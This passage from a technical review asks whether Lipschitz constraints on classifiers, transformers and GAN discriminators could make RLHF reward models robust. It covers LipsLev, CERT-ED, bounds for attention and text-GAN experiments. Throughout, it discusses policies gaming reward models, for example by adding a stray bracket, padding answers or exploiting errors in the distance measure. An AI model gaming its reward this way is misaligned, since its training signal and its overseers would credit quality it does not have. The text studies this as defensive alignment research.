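G = ‖w₁ − w₂‖ · M(K) · M(E)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the last-layer weights of the two classes. M(E) is the farthest one character edit can move the text in embedding space, which is the larger of the greatest embedding length and the greatest distance between two embeddings. M(K) is the sum of the norms of the filter's weights at each position in the window, because every character passes under each position once. LipsLev divides each layer by its own constant during training, which makes G at most 1. With that bound, if the top class leads by 2.7, any two edits leave it ahead by at least 0.7, so the prediction doesn't change.

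On AG-News, the best LipsLev classifier labeled 74.80 percent of items correctly. For 38.80 percent of items, it gave the right label and certified that no single edit could change it. For 13.93 percent, it did the same for any two edits. The exhaustive search found that 62.07 percent were labeled correctly and stayed correct under any single edit, so the bound missed more than a third of them. The bound is faster, taking about a hundredth of a second per item.

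The constraint greatly reduced accuracy on SST-2, a set of short movie-review sentences that a classifier must label positive or negative. In one set of runs, an unconstrained model reached 87.2 percent and a constrained model of the same design reached 66.6 percent, while always giving the same answer would score 55.7 percent. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried a softer constraint, adding the estimated Lipschitz constant to the loss. With a weak penalty, the model stayed accurate but almost none of its predictions had a certificate. With a strong penalty, it did little better than always giving the same answer. These classifiers are tiny by current standards, and a larger network might lose less accuracy.

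The layer-by-layer argument also has a gap. Suppose a filter adds neighboring values, and its input is the sequence 1, 1 with zeros on either side. The output is 1, 2, 1. If a 0 is inserted between the two ones, the output becomes 1, 1, 1, 1. The ERP distance between the inputs is 0, because an inserted zero adds nothing to it, but the distance between the outputs is 2, so no finite Lipschitz constant can hold. The final formula avoids this problem because M(E) counts each edit even if the inserted vector is zero, but it can fail too. Suppose the letters a and b have the values 1 and −1, the filter has 12 weights that alternate between 1 and −1, and the text is a long run of "ababab". Inserting one extra "a" in the middle changes the summed output by 30, while the formula allows 24. With 10 weights, the change is exactly the 20 that the formula allows. The filters in the experiments were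 5 and 10 characters wide, and in every setting the certified share at one edit was no higher than the share confirmed by exhaustive search. The reported figures may well be right, but the theorem as stated doesn't guarantee them.

LipsLev also differs substantially from a reward model. It takes single characters as input, while a language model takes tokens, and changing one character can make the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) split a word differently. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with the transformer architecture, which the next section covers.

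### CERT-ED

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) gets a limit in edit distance without constraining the network. The method deletes each word at random with a fixed probability, labels the remaining text with a classifier, repeats this many times and takes the most common label. The tests used RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, trained further on texts with words missing.

Suppose that two texts differ in one word and the method deletes each word with probability 0.9 before each vote. Nine times in ten the differing word is deleted, and the remaining fragments then have the same distribution for both texts. So the share of votes for a label can differ by at most 0.1 between the two texts. If they differ by r word edits, the share can differ by at most 1 − 0.9^r. The prediction is safe as long as the leading label's share exceeds the runner-up's by at least twice that, because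 the leader may lose that much and the runner-up may gain it. With vote shares of 0.95 and 0.05, this holds for up to 5 word edits, and with a unanimous vote it holds for up to 6.

Brau and colleagues describe a similar equivalence for images, where voting over copies of an image with random noise added amounts to a Lipschitz constraint on a rescaled vote share. In CERT-ED, the vote share has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1 per word edit. The guarantee is probabilistic because the method estimates vote shares from samples. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 samples to predict a label and 4,000 to compute the safe number of edits, at 95 percent confidence.

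Across five datasets, CERT-ED's median prediction was safe against 2 to 8 word edits. Its accuracy on unaltered text was 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points lower than the ordinary classifier's. On AG-News, accuracy fell from 94.84 to 93.33 percent with 80 percent of the words deleted, so the classifier recognized the topic from about eight words of a 38-word item. When an attack called TextFooler swapped words for similar ones, the ordinary classifier was 22.1 percent accurate and CERT-ED was 56.1 percent accurate.

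These results are much better than LipsLev's, and they come from a transformer, but they don't transfer directly to reward models. A reader can tell from a few surviving words that an article is about sport, but not whether an argument holds together or a calculation is right. A reward model that saw only such fragments would probably be unable to judge most of what it is meant to judge. Running a large reward model thousands of times for each sampled response would also take a lot of compute, although a training run might need fewer passes because it needs scores, not certificates.

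### A policy can change every word

Both methods address an attacker who makes a few changes to a given text. A policy can instead write any response from scratch, and the limit on how much the score can change grows with the number of edits. With a limit of K per token edit, the scores of two unrelated 200-token responses can differ by up to 200 × K. CERT-ED's vote share can move by 0.1 after one word edit, by 0.65 after ten, and by more than 0.99, nearly its whole range, after fifty. Huang and colleagues list this as a limitation because attackers may make many edits.

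Sampled answers to the same prompt often differ in most of their words, so a limit K on the reward change per edit hardly restricts the advantages within a group unless K is very small. To keep any two 200-token responses within 3.6 points of each other, K must be at most 0.018. But then the rewards of two responses that differ in one token can differ by at most 0.018, which under the Bradley-Terry model gives the better response at most a 50.45 percent chance of being preferred. The reward model could no longer learn a strong preference between responses that differ by a word or two.

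A moderate K limits how much reward a small trick can gain. If the policy learns to add a stray bracket to every response, each response gains at most K from it, and the KL penalty may outweigh that gain. A trick that takes thirty tokens may gain 30K, and padding an answer may gain K for every added token. LipsLev allows this because it sums over positions, so its scores can grow with length. Verified items in AG-News averaged 259 characters and unverified ones 228. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that one character matters less to the meaning of a longer text. Another possible reason is that longer texts have more positions to sum, so their margins can be larger while each edit stays within the same limit.

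### When one edit changes the quality

A more basic objection, raised in the first section with the example of one wrong digit, is that true quality isn't smooth in edit distance either. Inserting "not" into a correct medical instruction may make it dangerous. A reward model with a tight limit has to get such pairs wrong. If the true qualities differ by Δ and the scores can differ by at most K, the errors on the two texts add up to at least Δ − K, so at least one error is (Δ − K)/2 or more. With Δ = 3 and K = 0.5, the reward model misjudges at least one of the texts by 1.25 points or more.

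Ackermann and colleagues assume that the true reward is Lipschitz in their argument about sharpness. If distance is counted in edits, these examples fit that assumption only if the constant is large enough to cover the worst of them, and a constant that large would also allow the bracket.

How much this matters probably depends on the task. Huang and colleagues note that the sentiment of a review can depend on a single adjective, while recognizing fake news usually relies on features spread over the whole text. In line with this, their accuracy loss was largest on movie reviews (5.2 points), where they suspect that single words such as "not" play a part, and smallest on spam (0.2 points). The contrast is stronger in LipsLev, which, with one choice of norm, certified 91.33 percent of fake-news articles against a single edit and 18.69 percent of SST-2 sentences, but the articles are much longer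 and the test included only 50 of them. By this reasoning, a smoothness constraint should do the least harm where a reward model judges tone or general helpfulness, and the most where it judges mathematics or code.

Edit distance can also overstate the difference between two texts. Two paraphrases may share almost no words, so the constraint lets their scores differ widely even though their quality is the same.

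### Distance in meaning

Measuring distance by meaning would answer the objection in principle. The two versions of the medical instruction would be far apart, the two paraphrases would be close together, and the bracket would hardly move response B. It is also much more plausible that quality changes gradually with meaning than with spelling. However, nobody has a definition of distance in meaning that is both general and reliable.

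A designer could use a separate network to turn each text into a vector and measure the distance between the vectors, but that network has errors of its own. Words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts, so a network trained on context may place them close together. If it gives a correct calculation and a copy with one wrong digit nearly the same vector, the constraint forces their scores to be nearly the same. If it places a gibberish text far from everything else, the constraint allows that text almost any score. Training a policy against the reward model would tend to find high scores where the distance is wrong, so the constraint partly replaces the reward model's brittleness with the distance's.

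Measuring distance between the reward model's own hidden states doesn't help either. A limit on the head then satisfies the constraint automatically, but the transformer underneath can still place the bracketed response far from its near-identical counterpart, as described in the first section.

Choosing a distance also risks circularity. The distance has to reflect every difference that matters to quality, even one digit in a sum, for true quality to be smooth, and it has to exclude all other differences for the constraint to remove spikes. A measure that did both would already contain much of the knowledge the reward model was meant to provide. It would still be easier to build than a reward model in one respect, since it only has to determine whether two texts are equivalent, not which is better.

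Researchers have therefore mostly settled for partial definitions of distance. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe earlier certification methods that allow an attacker only to replace words from a fixed list of synonyms. It is reasonable to assume that these replacements preserve quality, but Huang and colleagues point out that inserting a single word takes the text outside the guarantee. A developer can also collect pairs that should score alike, such as a response and its paraphrase, and penalize any difference between their scores (covered in a later section). In Lipschitz terms, this sets the distance to zero for the listed pairs and leaves all other pairs unconstrained, so the policy can still gain reward from rewordings unlike any on the list.

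## Lipschitz bounds for transformers

Computing a Lipschitz bound from a network's weights requires a finite Lipschitz constant for every layer. Matrix multiplications and the usual activation functions have finite constants, but standard attention, the layer through which tokens influence one another, does not. Today's reward models are transformers, so a developer who wants a guaranteed bound has to change the attention layer or accept a bound that holds only for inputs of restricted size.

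### Why standard attention has no global constant

At each position, attention outputs a weighted average of vectors from across the text. The layer multiplies each token's vector x by three learned matrices, which gives a query Qx, a key Kx and a value Vx. The output at position i is

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ Vxⱼ, with Pᵢⱼ proportional to exp(Qxᵢ · Kxⱼ / √d)

where d is the number of entries in a query. The function that turns the dot products into weights, called softmax, makes the weights at each position add up to 1.

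Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. An example with three tokens shows why. Let their vectors be the single numbers x, s and −s, and let every learned matrix equal 1. At x = 0, all three dot products for the first token are 0, so each weight is 1/3 and the first token's output is 0. A small increase in x moves weight from −s to s, which increases the output. The output's slope at x = 0 is 2s²/3 + 1/3, where 2s²/3 is the variance of the three numbers. With s = 10, raising x from 0 to 0.1 moves the output from 0 to about 5.8. The slope grows without bound as s increases.

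The slope grows with the square of s because attention multiplies inputs together. A larger s makes the weights change faster with x and also puts the values farther apart. The softmax does not cause this growth. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that its Lipschitz constant is 1/2 and reports a measured value of 0.4999 on attention scores from GPT-2, an older language model.

### Bounds for inputs of limited size

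A reward model's vocabulary is finite, so its token embeddings have a maximum norm, and texts of limited length can produce only finitely many inputs to any later layer. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, therefore consider it a mild assumption that inputs stay within some radius R. Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on such a region, but Kim and colleagues had already warned that a finite constant may be too large to be useful, and that each layer's range depends on the layers before it.

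Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out how large it can be. For masked attention, in which each position uses only itself and earlier tokens, as in most language models, they proved

Lip ≤ √3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n)

n is the number of tokens, A combines the query and key matrices with the 1/√d scaling, and ‖·‖ is the spectral norm. If both norms and R are 1, the bound is about 35 for 200 tokens and 69 for 800. If R is 10 instead, the bound is about 2,456 for 200 tokens. The bound grows with the square root of n and, for large R, with the square of the input size R.

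The local Lipschitz constant of an attention layer can grow more slowly with text length on real text than in the worst case. Castin and colleagues measured it for single attention layers in BERT and a randomly initialized GPT-2, using extracts of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and AG-News. It grew roughly as the fourth root of the length, so a text 16 times as long had about twice the constant. When they chose input vectors to make the constant as large as possible, it grew as the square root. In a pretrained GPT-2, it sometimes grew faster than the square root, apparently because longer inputs also had larger vectors.

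Part of this growth comes from how the bound measures distance. If every position puts most of its attention weight on one token, moving that token by δ moves all n outputs by about δ each, a total Euclidean change of about √n · δ. A reward model's head uses only the final position. If the next layer averages the n outputs evenly at that position, its output there moves by only about δ, and the factor √n disappears. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants does not account for this cancellation.

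Defining the distance between two texts as the largest change at any single position avoids the factor, but it weakens the limit. In the earlier example, where any two different tokens lie 0.8 apart, a response with one replaced token is 0.8 from the original, and so is a response with all 200 tokens replaced. A Lipschitz constant of K therefore lets either response's score differ from the original's by up to 0.8K. The limit caps the range of scores but no longer restricts small edits more than large ones.

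### Replacements for the standard parts

Kim and colleagues proposed L2 attention, which bases the weights on distance instead of the dot product:

Pᵢⱼ proportional to exp(−‖Qxᵢ − Qxⱼ‖² / √d)

Queries and keys now share one matrix, which the proof requires. A token far from the query gets almost no weight, so it no longer has much effect on the average. The table gives the slope at x = 0 for the three tokens x, s and −s, again with every matrix equal to 1.

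| s | Dot-product attention | L2 attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 67 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 6,667 | 1.0 |

For L2 attention, this slope never exceeds about 1.65 for any s. In general, Kim and colleagues' bound for L2 attention depends on the weights and the text length n, but not on the size of the inputs. It grows roughly as log n when distance is measured by the largest change in any entry, and as √n · log n under Euclidean distance.

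They measured how Lipschitz attention affects test loss in character-level language models trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. With four layers, the test loss was 1.032 for dot-product attention, 1.040 for L2 attention and 1.135 for L2 attention divided by its bound, which limits the attention layer's Lipschitz constant to at most 1. Adding layers closed most of the gap, and the best losses at any depth were 1.017, 1.008 and 1.029, respectively. Dot-product models failed to train beyond 10 layers at the fixed learning rate used, while both L2 versions trained stably with 18. However, the models were small and only their attention layers were bounded, so the experiments did not bound the Lipschitz constant of a complete network.

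LipsFormer, a 2023 design for image transformers by Qi and colleagues, uses cosine similarity. According to Luo and colleagues, its attention weights depend on the angle between query and key, so large vectors can't produce large scores. Small vectors can still cause trouble, because dividing a vector by its own length has a slope of 1 over that length, which grows without limit near zero unless the formula adds a small constant to the divisor. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that LipsFormer's official code sets this constant to zero, which may rule out any bound.

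Residual connections cause a separate problem. A transformer adds each block's output to its input, giving x + block(x). If the block has constant 1, the sum can have constant 2, and 24 such connections in a row allow 2²⁴, or about 17 million. A weighted average avoids this:

(1 − 1/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x)

With N residual connections and blocks of constant 1, the whole stack has constant 1, but each block can change its input only slightly. The bound grows quickly if the blocks have larger constants. With N = 24 and blocks of constant 227, each connection multiplies the bound by about 10.4.

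### Training under an enforced bound

Newhouse and colleagues combined these ideas and enforced the limits throughout training. They kept dot-product attention but divided the dot products by d instead of √d, which gives attention a Lipschitz constant of 1 when its inputs have norm 1. They used weighted residual connections, removed the normalization layers, rescaled the activation function so that its steepest slope is 1, and capped the size of the token embeddings. After every training step, they reduced the spectral norm of any other weight matrix that exceeded a chosen cap. From these limits they computed an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant layer by layer, measuring the distance between two sequences by the position where they differ most.

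The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, affected the results. AdamW, the usual choice, makes updates whose spectral norm nobody controls. Muon makes updates whose spectral norm is at most the learning rate η, so the designer knows in advance how much a matrix can grow in one step. Even ordinary weight decay, which shrinks the weights by a fraction λη at each step, then gives a strict limit. Growth and shrinkage balance when

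‖W‖ · (1 − λη) + η = ‖W‖

which gives ‖W‖ = 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, the norm can't pass 10.

Newhouse and colleagues also introduced a "spectral soft cap", an approximate method for lowering only the singular values above a cap. In the earlier example, spectral normalization left singular values of 1 and 1/3, while an exact cap at 1 would leave 1 and 1. Across 1,600 small image classifiers and 800 small transformers, Muon reached lower loss at lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. Two image classifiers with the same 45 percent accuracy had bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8, and the one with the lower bound kept more accuracy under adversarial attack. This result doesn't show that the same holds for text, because pixels are continuous inputs.

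A transformer with about 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted 60 percent of the next tokens correctly on Shakespeare's text. Its loss was 1.29, against 1.47 for a published baseline that was larger but perhaps poorly tuned. The network had only three layers, so the bound had few layers over which to compound. The next experiment used a model with 145 million parameters and internet text, starting from a heavily optimized public baseline.

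| Model | Upper bound | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public baseline | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Weight cap 1, spectral normalization | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Weight cap 8, soft cap | 10^110 | 36.5% | 292 |
| Weight cap 8, spectral normalization | 10^134 | 36.2% | 103 |
| Weight cap 16, spectral normalization | 10^264 | 39.5% | 160 |

The last model needed four times as many training tokens as the baseline to match it. The same architecture without weight caps diverged during training, so the caps stabilized training as normalization layers usually do. But enforcing a bound small enough to be meaningful reduced accuracy by almost half.

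Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, designed a transformer in which each layer takes a small downhill step on a convex function. In one dimension, their feed-forward layer computes x − τw · max(0, wx + b), whose slope is either 1 or 1 − τw². The slope stays between −1 and 1 if τ is at most 2/w². They prove that such transformers can approximate any function with the same kind of Lipschitz limit on a bounded domain, but they don't prove that training finds these functions. The Lipschitz constant of 1 also applies only to changes in the token being processed while the rest of the text stays fixed. The constant for changes to the surrounding text is finite but depends on the domain and the depth, and edits to a response generally change that text too. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that a Lipschitz constraint, applied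 through the optimizer, improved how well language models learned "impossible languages", though better learning is a different goal from a small guaranteed bound.

Reward models also start from pretrained language models, which use standard attention, normalization layers and residual connections. Replacing these parts after pretraining would change what the network computes, so a developer would probably need a base model pretrained under the constraint. The accuracy losses above suggest that such a model would be much weaker. It is an open question how much its weaker next-token prediction would harm a reward model's judgments.

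### What a bound of 10^264 rules out

A Lipschitz bound of 10^264 is too large to rule out anything that could happen in practice. Newhouse and colleagues cap each embedding's norm at 1, so any two texts are at most 2 apart by their distance measure, and the bound allows their outputs to differ by 2 × 10^264. The largest value they saw inside the network, over a batch of 393,000 tokens, was 160.

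The gap arises because the calculation multiplies the worst-case bounds of all the layers, but there may be no single input that is the worst case for every layer at once, as the earlier two-layer example showed. With a weight cap of 16, the bound for one feed-forward block is 16²/1.13, or about 227. In a network with 24 weighted residual connections, 12 such blocks alone multiply the total by more than a trillion. Attention increases it further because its bound grows with the size of its inputs.

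The true constant could therefore be 50 or 10^100, and the upper bound is consistent with both. The bound also can't be used to rank models, since a network with a bound of 10^110 may be more sensitive than one with a bound of 10^264. The small activations suggest that the network operates far from the worst case, but they don't measure its sensitivity. For example, sin(100t) stays between −1 and 1, but its slope reaches 100.

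To be useful for a reward model, the bound would have to be small relative to the range of its scores. If scores run from −10 to 10 and texts are at most 2 apart, a constant of 10 or more puts no limit on the scores of the two most distant texts. Searching for places where the score changes steeply gives lower bounds on the constant. With text, the most direct search is to edit a response, score both versions and divide the difference in score by the distance between them.

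### Dividing by the constant changes nothing

Any reward model r with Lipschitz constant L can be made 1-Lipschitz by dividing its scores by L, and Furuya and colleagues use this to justify studying only the 1-Lipschitz case. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy depends only on r/β, so it stays the same if the developer also divides β by L. If the developer leaves β alone, dividing the scores by L has the same effect as multiplying β by L. When L > 1, this keeps the policy closer to the reference model, but it weakens good and bad incentives equally. In the invented example, response B leads A by 3.6 without deserving it, and C leads A by 1.2 and does deserve it. Dividing by 7.2 reduces these gaps to 0.5 and 0.17, so the undeserved lead is still three times as large as the deserved one. Without a KL penalty, dividing the scores shrinks every advantage by the same factor, which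 amounts to a smaller step size in the policy-gradient update.

Applying spectral normalization after training can simply rescale the scores. In a ReLU network without bias terms, dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm divides every score by the product of those norms, so every ranking stays the same. In a transformer, smaller queries and keys also make the attention weights more even, so normalization after training changes the scores in ways not learned from preference data.

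A Lipschitz limit changes the relative sizes of a reward model's score gaps only if it binds during training. Suppose the training data contain two pairs of texts. The texts in the near pair are 0.5 apart, and someone preferred the version with a stray bracket to the version without it. The texts in the far pair are 4 apart, and someone preferred a correct answer to a vague one. The table shows the score gaps after ordinary training, after dividing the scores by 7.2, and after training with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

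| Pair | Distance | Ordinary training | Divided by 7.2 | Trained under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near (bracket) | 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Far (correct answer) | 4 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 3.6 |

Both modified reward models satisfy the limit, but only the last one changes the balance between the pairs. With β = 1, it multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 37 and the odds of the bracket by only 1.6. If ordinary training had kept both gaps within the limit, the constraint would have had no effect.

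The Lipschitz limit constrains the reward model only if the scale of the scores is fixed. The Bradley-Terry loss fixes it, because a score gap of 1 always means a 73 percent probability that the higher-scoring text is preferred. If a developer adds a learned multiplier τ and fits σ(τ · gap), a reward model with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and τ = 7.2 can match the unconstrained fit exactly. An unconstrained head on top of a constrained transformer has the same effect, since its weights can grow to restore any scale. Newhouse and colleagues therefore include the final multiplier in the bound. It was 8 in their 10-Lipschitz model.

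The weight caps can constrain a network even when its overall Lipschitz bound is too large to be useful. In the 145-million-parameter experiments, for example, the uncapped network diverged and the capped ones trained. Similar caps might also flatten score spikes in a reward model, but a bound of 10^264 wouldn't guarantee it, so the only way to know would be to measure the scores.

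## Experiments with penalized discriminators for text

A gradient penalty or spectral normalization might flatten the scores of a network that reads text even when nobody can compute a useful Lipschitz bound for the network. Only experiments can settle this, and most existing ones come from text GANs. Most of the discriminators in these experiments were small, and researchers judged them by the sentences the generator produced, not by whether their scores agreed with human preferences.

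### A character model with a gradient penalty

In 2017, Gulrajani and colleagues used the gradient penalty to train a text generator on sentences from the Google Billion Word dataset, cut to 32 characters. The generator and discriminator are both small convolutional networks. The generator turns one random vector into 32 rows of character probabilities, which the discriminator takes directly as input. Printed sentences use the most probable character in each row.

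The output resembles English without making sense, as in "Solice Norkedin pring in since". The generator probably misspells words often because it has to choose each character independently of the others. The same approach with the ordinary GAN loss produced nothing comparable, though Gulrajani and colleagues do not claim that it never could. They also left open whether the method would scale beyond a toy model.

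### Why soft text is easy to recognize

In real text, every row is a one-hot vector (a single 1 and zeros elsewhere), while the generator's softmax never gives exactly 0 or 1. A discriminator can therefore separate the two perfectly by summing the squares of the numbers in a row, without learning anything about English. The sum is 1 for a one-hot vector and less than 1 for any softmax output, for example 0.82 for the row (0.9, 0.1).

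Haidar, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues (2019) illustrate the problem with a two-word language in *Latent Code and Text-based Generative Adversarial Networks for Soft-text Generation*. The real words are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the generator's outputs lie on the line segment between them. A discriminator can easily tell the two points from the line, and they warn that this makes the generator's gradient more likely to vanish. With the ordinary GAN loss, this can happen no matter how close the generator gets to real text.

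A Lipschitz limit bounds how differently a discriminator can score soft text and the real text near it. With a two-character alphabet, the row (0.9, 0.1) lies 0.14 from (1, 0), and 32 such rows together lie 0.8 from the text they round to. If that text is real, a 1-Lipschitz discriminator can score the soft version at most 0.8 lower, and at most 0.08 lower once the generator is 99 percent sure of each character. The discriminator can still use softness to tell generated text from real text. Replacing one character of a real text moves it by √2, or about 1.41. If the generator is less than 82 percent sure of each of the 32 characters, its softness moves the text further than one wrong character would.

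Haidar and colleagues changed the real text instead. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence into a vector and then reconstructs it, and gave the discriminator the reconstruction, which also consists of softmax rows. In the two-word picture, each real word becomes a short segment on the generator's line. They kept a gradient penalty with the usual weight of 10 and five discriminator updates per generator update. A policy in RLHF samples whole tokens, so its responses reach the reward model in the same format as human text and this cue doesn't exist. The part of the penalty's success that came from handling the cue therefore isn't evidence about reward models.

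### Comparison with an ordinary language model

A page of samples was a weak test of the character model. For *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018) trained several kinds of text GAN and an ordinary language model on 600,000 short sentences. Two of the GANs used the gradient penalty and passed softmax rows to the discriminator. One had the convolutional generator from 2017, and the other had an LSTM, a recurrent network that produces a sentence one token at a time. They allowed 100 trials to find good settings for each model, then trained the best version seven more times because GAN results vary a lot between runs.

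The experiments compared the models on several measures. The Fréchet distance is the distance between two Gaussians, one fitted to a pretrained network's vectors for real sentences and the other to its vectors for generated sentences. The reverse language model score comes from training a new language model on the generated sentences and testing it on real ones, so it penalizes both bad sentences and a lack of variety. Lower is better for both. Human raters also scored 200 sentences per model from 1 to 5.

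| Model | What trains the generator | Fréchet distance | Reverse score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | Next-token prediction | 0.273 | 80.3 | 3.37 |
| Convolutional GAN, gradient penalty | Gradient through the discriminator | 1.81 | 4,000 | 1.88 |
| LSTM GAN, gradient penalty | Gradient through the discriminator | 1.464 | 2,273 | 1.40 |
| SeqGAN, simplest version | Policy gradient | 0.316 | 94.6 | 3.49 |

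Real sentences got a human rating of 4.27. If the reverse score is a perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between), 4,000 is about what guessing at random from the 4,000-token vocabulary would give.

The penalized GANs did far worse than the other models, but this doesn't establish that the penalty was the cause, because SeqGAN started from a pretrained language model while the penalized GANs were trained from scratch. The penalty made training from scratch possible, but the results were still poor. Adversarial training also added little to the pretrained models. The hyperparameter search, scored by Fréchet distance, selected the lowest generator learning rate after pretraining, which amounts to almost no GAN training.

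The choice of measure also mattered. BLEU, which counts the word sequences that generated and real text share, was 0.197 for the penalized LSTM GAN and 0.204 for the language model, even though the GAN's scored sentences included one that begins "a young woman is sitting on a into into".

### Spectral normalization on sentence codes

*SALSA-TEXT* (Gagnon-Marchand, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2018) applied spectral normalization to a discriminator built from transformer blocks, one of the earlier uses of the method on a transformer that evaluates language. The discriminator evaluated continuous codes that an autoencoder produced from each sentence, rather than the text itself.

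Gagnon-Marchand and colleagues tested two existing designs. In the adversarial autoencoder (AAE), the discriminator pushes the codes towards an even spread over a sphere, so that the decoder can turn a random point on the sphere into a sentence. In the adversarially regularized autoencoder (ARAE), a generator learns to produce codes that look like those of real sentences. They replaced the networks in both designs with transformers and applied spectral normalization to the weights of the adversarial parts. They dropped layer normalization from those parts because it didn't help alongside spectral normalization. Their attention layers use dot products, so normalizing the weights doesn't bound the Lipschitz constant, as the previous section explains.

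The dataset contained about 184,000 news sentences, averaging 23 words each. Perplexity here measures how unlikely the generated sentences are under a language model trained on news, and reverse perplexity is the reverse score described above.

| Design | Reverse perplexity | Perplexity | Human fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE, original | 10,309 | 88 | 2.60 |
| AAE, transformer and spectral normalization | 822 | 61 | 2.70 |
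| ARAE, original | 8,857 | 37 | 2.85 |
| ARAE, transformer and spectral normalization | 1,008 | 106 | 2.65 |

Both designs produced much more varied sentences than the original ARAE, which had collapsed onto one kind of sentence. All six of its printed samples begin with "A man", and most go on to describe a crime or an arrest. Its individual sentences were fluent enough, which is why it has the best perplexity and the best human rating. The raters saw only 18 sentences per model, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 in their ratings mean little.

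The new versions changed the architecture and the normalization together. Gagnon-Marchand and colleagues report no version with transformers but without spectral normalization, so these results don't show how much the normalization contributed, if anything.

### Regularizers without a Lipschitz target

ScratchGAN is closer to RLHF because its generator samples whole words and learns by policy gradient. In *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (2019), de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues tried to train it without pretraining the generator as a language model. Their discriminator is an LSTM that estimates, after every word, the probability D that the text so far is real. The generator's reward for that word is 2D − 1, which always lies between −1 and 1. This range limits how high the reward can spike but not how steeply it can change.

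"Training Language GANs from Scratch" regularized the discriminator with weight decay, layer normalization (which rescales each hidden vector to a standard mean and spread), and dropout (which sets random parts of the input to zero during training). In an ablation that added the method's components one at a time, larger batches gave the biggest gain, and discriminator regularization also helped substantially. On a dataset of news sentences, the complete method reached a Fréchet distance of 0.015, against 0.084 for an earlier design trained without pretraining. Across 50 random seeds, the distance averaged 0.018 with a standard deviation of 0.0008, and no run collapsed.

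de Masson d'Autume and colleagues think that regularization helped because it stopped the discriminator from memorizing the training data, which gave the generator a smoother signal. That is plausible, but the ablation measured the quality of the sentences and not the steepness of the scores. None of the three regularizers enforces a Lipschitz limit. Layer normalization can even make a network steeper, since it divides each vector by its spread and so magnifies changes when the spread is below 1. Weight decay also seems to have been optional, because the range of settings that gave good results included a weight decay of zero.

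Limiting a discriminator's slope may not prevent it from memorizing its training data. When Gulrajani and colleagues trained GANs on only 1,000 images of handwritten digits, the discriminator overfitted whether they used a gradient penalty or weight clipping. A discriminator can give each training example its own score without exceeding the slope limit if the examples are far apart, as whole sentences usually are.

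Several other techniques from image GANs failed in ScratchGAN, including a Wasserstein loss and five discriminator updates per generator update, which was the default with the gradient penalty. Its best settings gave the discriminator a much higher learning rate than the generator, about 98 times higher on news sentences and 18 times higher on Wikipedia text. The final model matched an ordinary language model on only some measures. Its perplexity on held-out news sentences was 154, against 42 for the language model, though perplexity favors the language model, which is trained to minimize it directly.

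### InitialGAN and its failed attempts

Ren and Li (2022) tried both a gradient penalty and spectral normalization in the same text GAN, *InitialGAN*. They first trained a network called an aligner, which gives each word in a sentence a vector. The generator then produces vectors, the discriminator judges sequences of them, and a fixed layer turns the generator's vectors back into words. The aligner learns a small region around each vector instead of a single point, so a slightly wrong vector usually still gives the right word.

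The successful version used the Wasserstein loss and a one-sided gradient penalty on random blends of real and generated vectors. The penalty's weight was 50, five times the value used in 2017. Ren and Li measured inverse BLEU, which treats the generated sentences as references and scores real sentences against them, so a generator needs both fluency and variety to score well. On image captions, InitialGAN scored 33.06 and an ordinary language model 32.03. On news sentences, the scores were 17.74 and 16.97, with ScratchGAN at 17.19. The training data scored 35.36 on captions and 20.62 on news. The leads are small, and BLEU is a weak measure, but InitialGAN also came first on a measure that compares sentence embeddings.

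An appendix lists what didn't work:

- spectral normalization of the discriminator
- a hinge loss (which ignores examples the discriminator already gets right by a margin), with either spectral normalization or a gradient penalty
- dropout in the discriminator, which had helped ScratchGAN

Ren and Li describe each failure in a line or two, without numbers. They don't specify how much they tuned spectral normalization, or whether it replaced the gradient penalty or was added to it. This is weak evidence, but it agrees with the robot experiments of Blondé and colleagues, where the gradient penalty worked much better than spectral normalization. It disagrees with the image results of Miyato and colleagues.

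A likely reason, though Ren and Li don't give it, is that spectral normalization worsened their main problem. They found that gradients shrank on the way from the discriminator back to the generator. An LSTM multiplies its output by a gate between 0 and 1, which shrinks the gradient. If the gates average 0.5, the gradient falls to a sixteenth over the two discriminator layers and two generator layers. Ren and Li added a layer normalization after the gate, which multiplies the gradient by about 1/σ, where σ is the spread of the hidden vector. With σ = 0.5, this doubles the gradient at each layer and offsets the gate's effect. Spectral normalization shrinks any weight matrix whose norm is above 1, which tends to shrink the gradient further.

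If weak gradients caused the failure, it matters less for RLHF, because a policy that learns from sampled responses uses only the reward model's scores, not its gradients. The experiments don't show that spectral normalization would fail on a reward model, or that a penalty would succeed there as it did here.

### A language model as the discriminator

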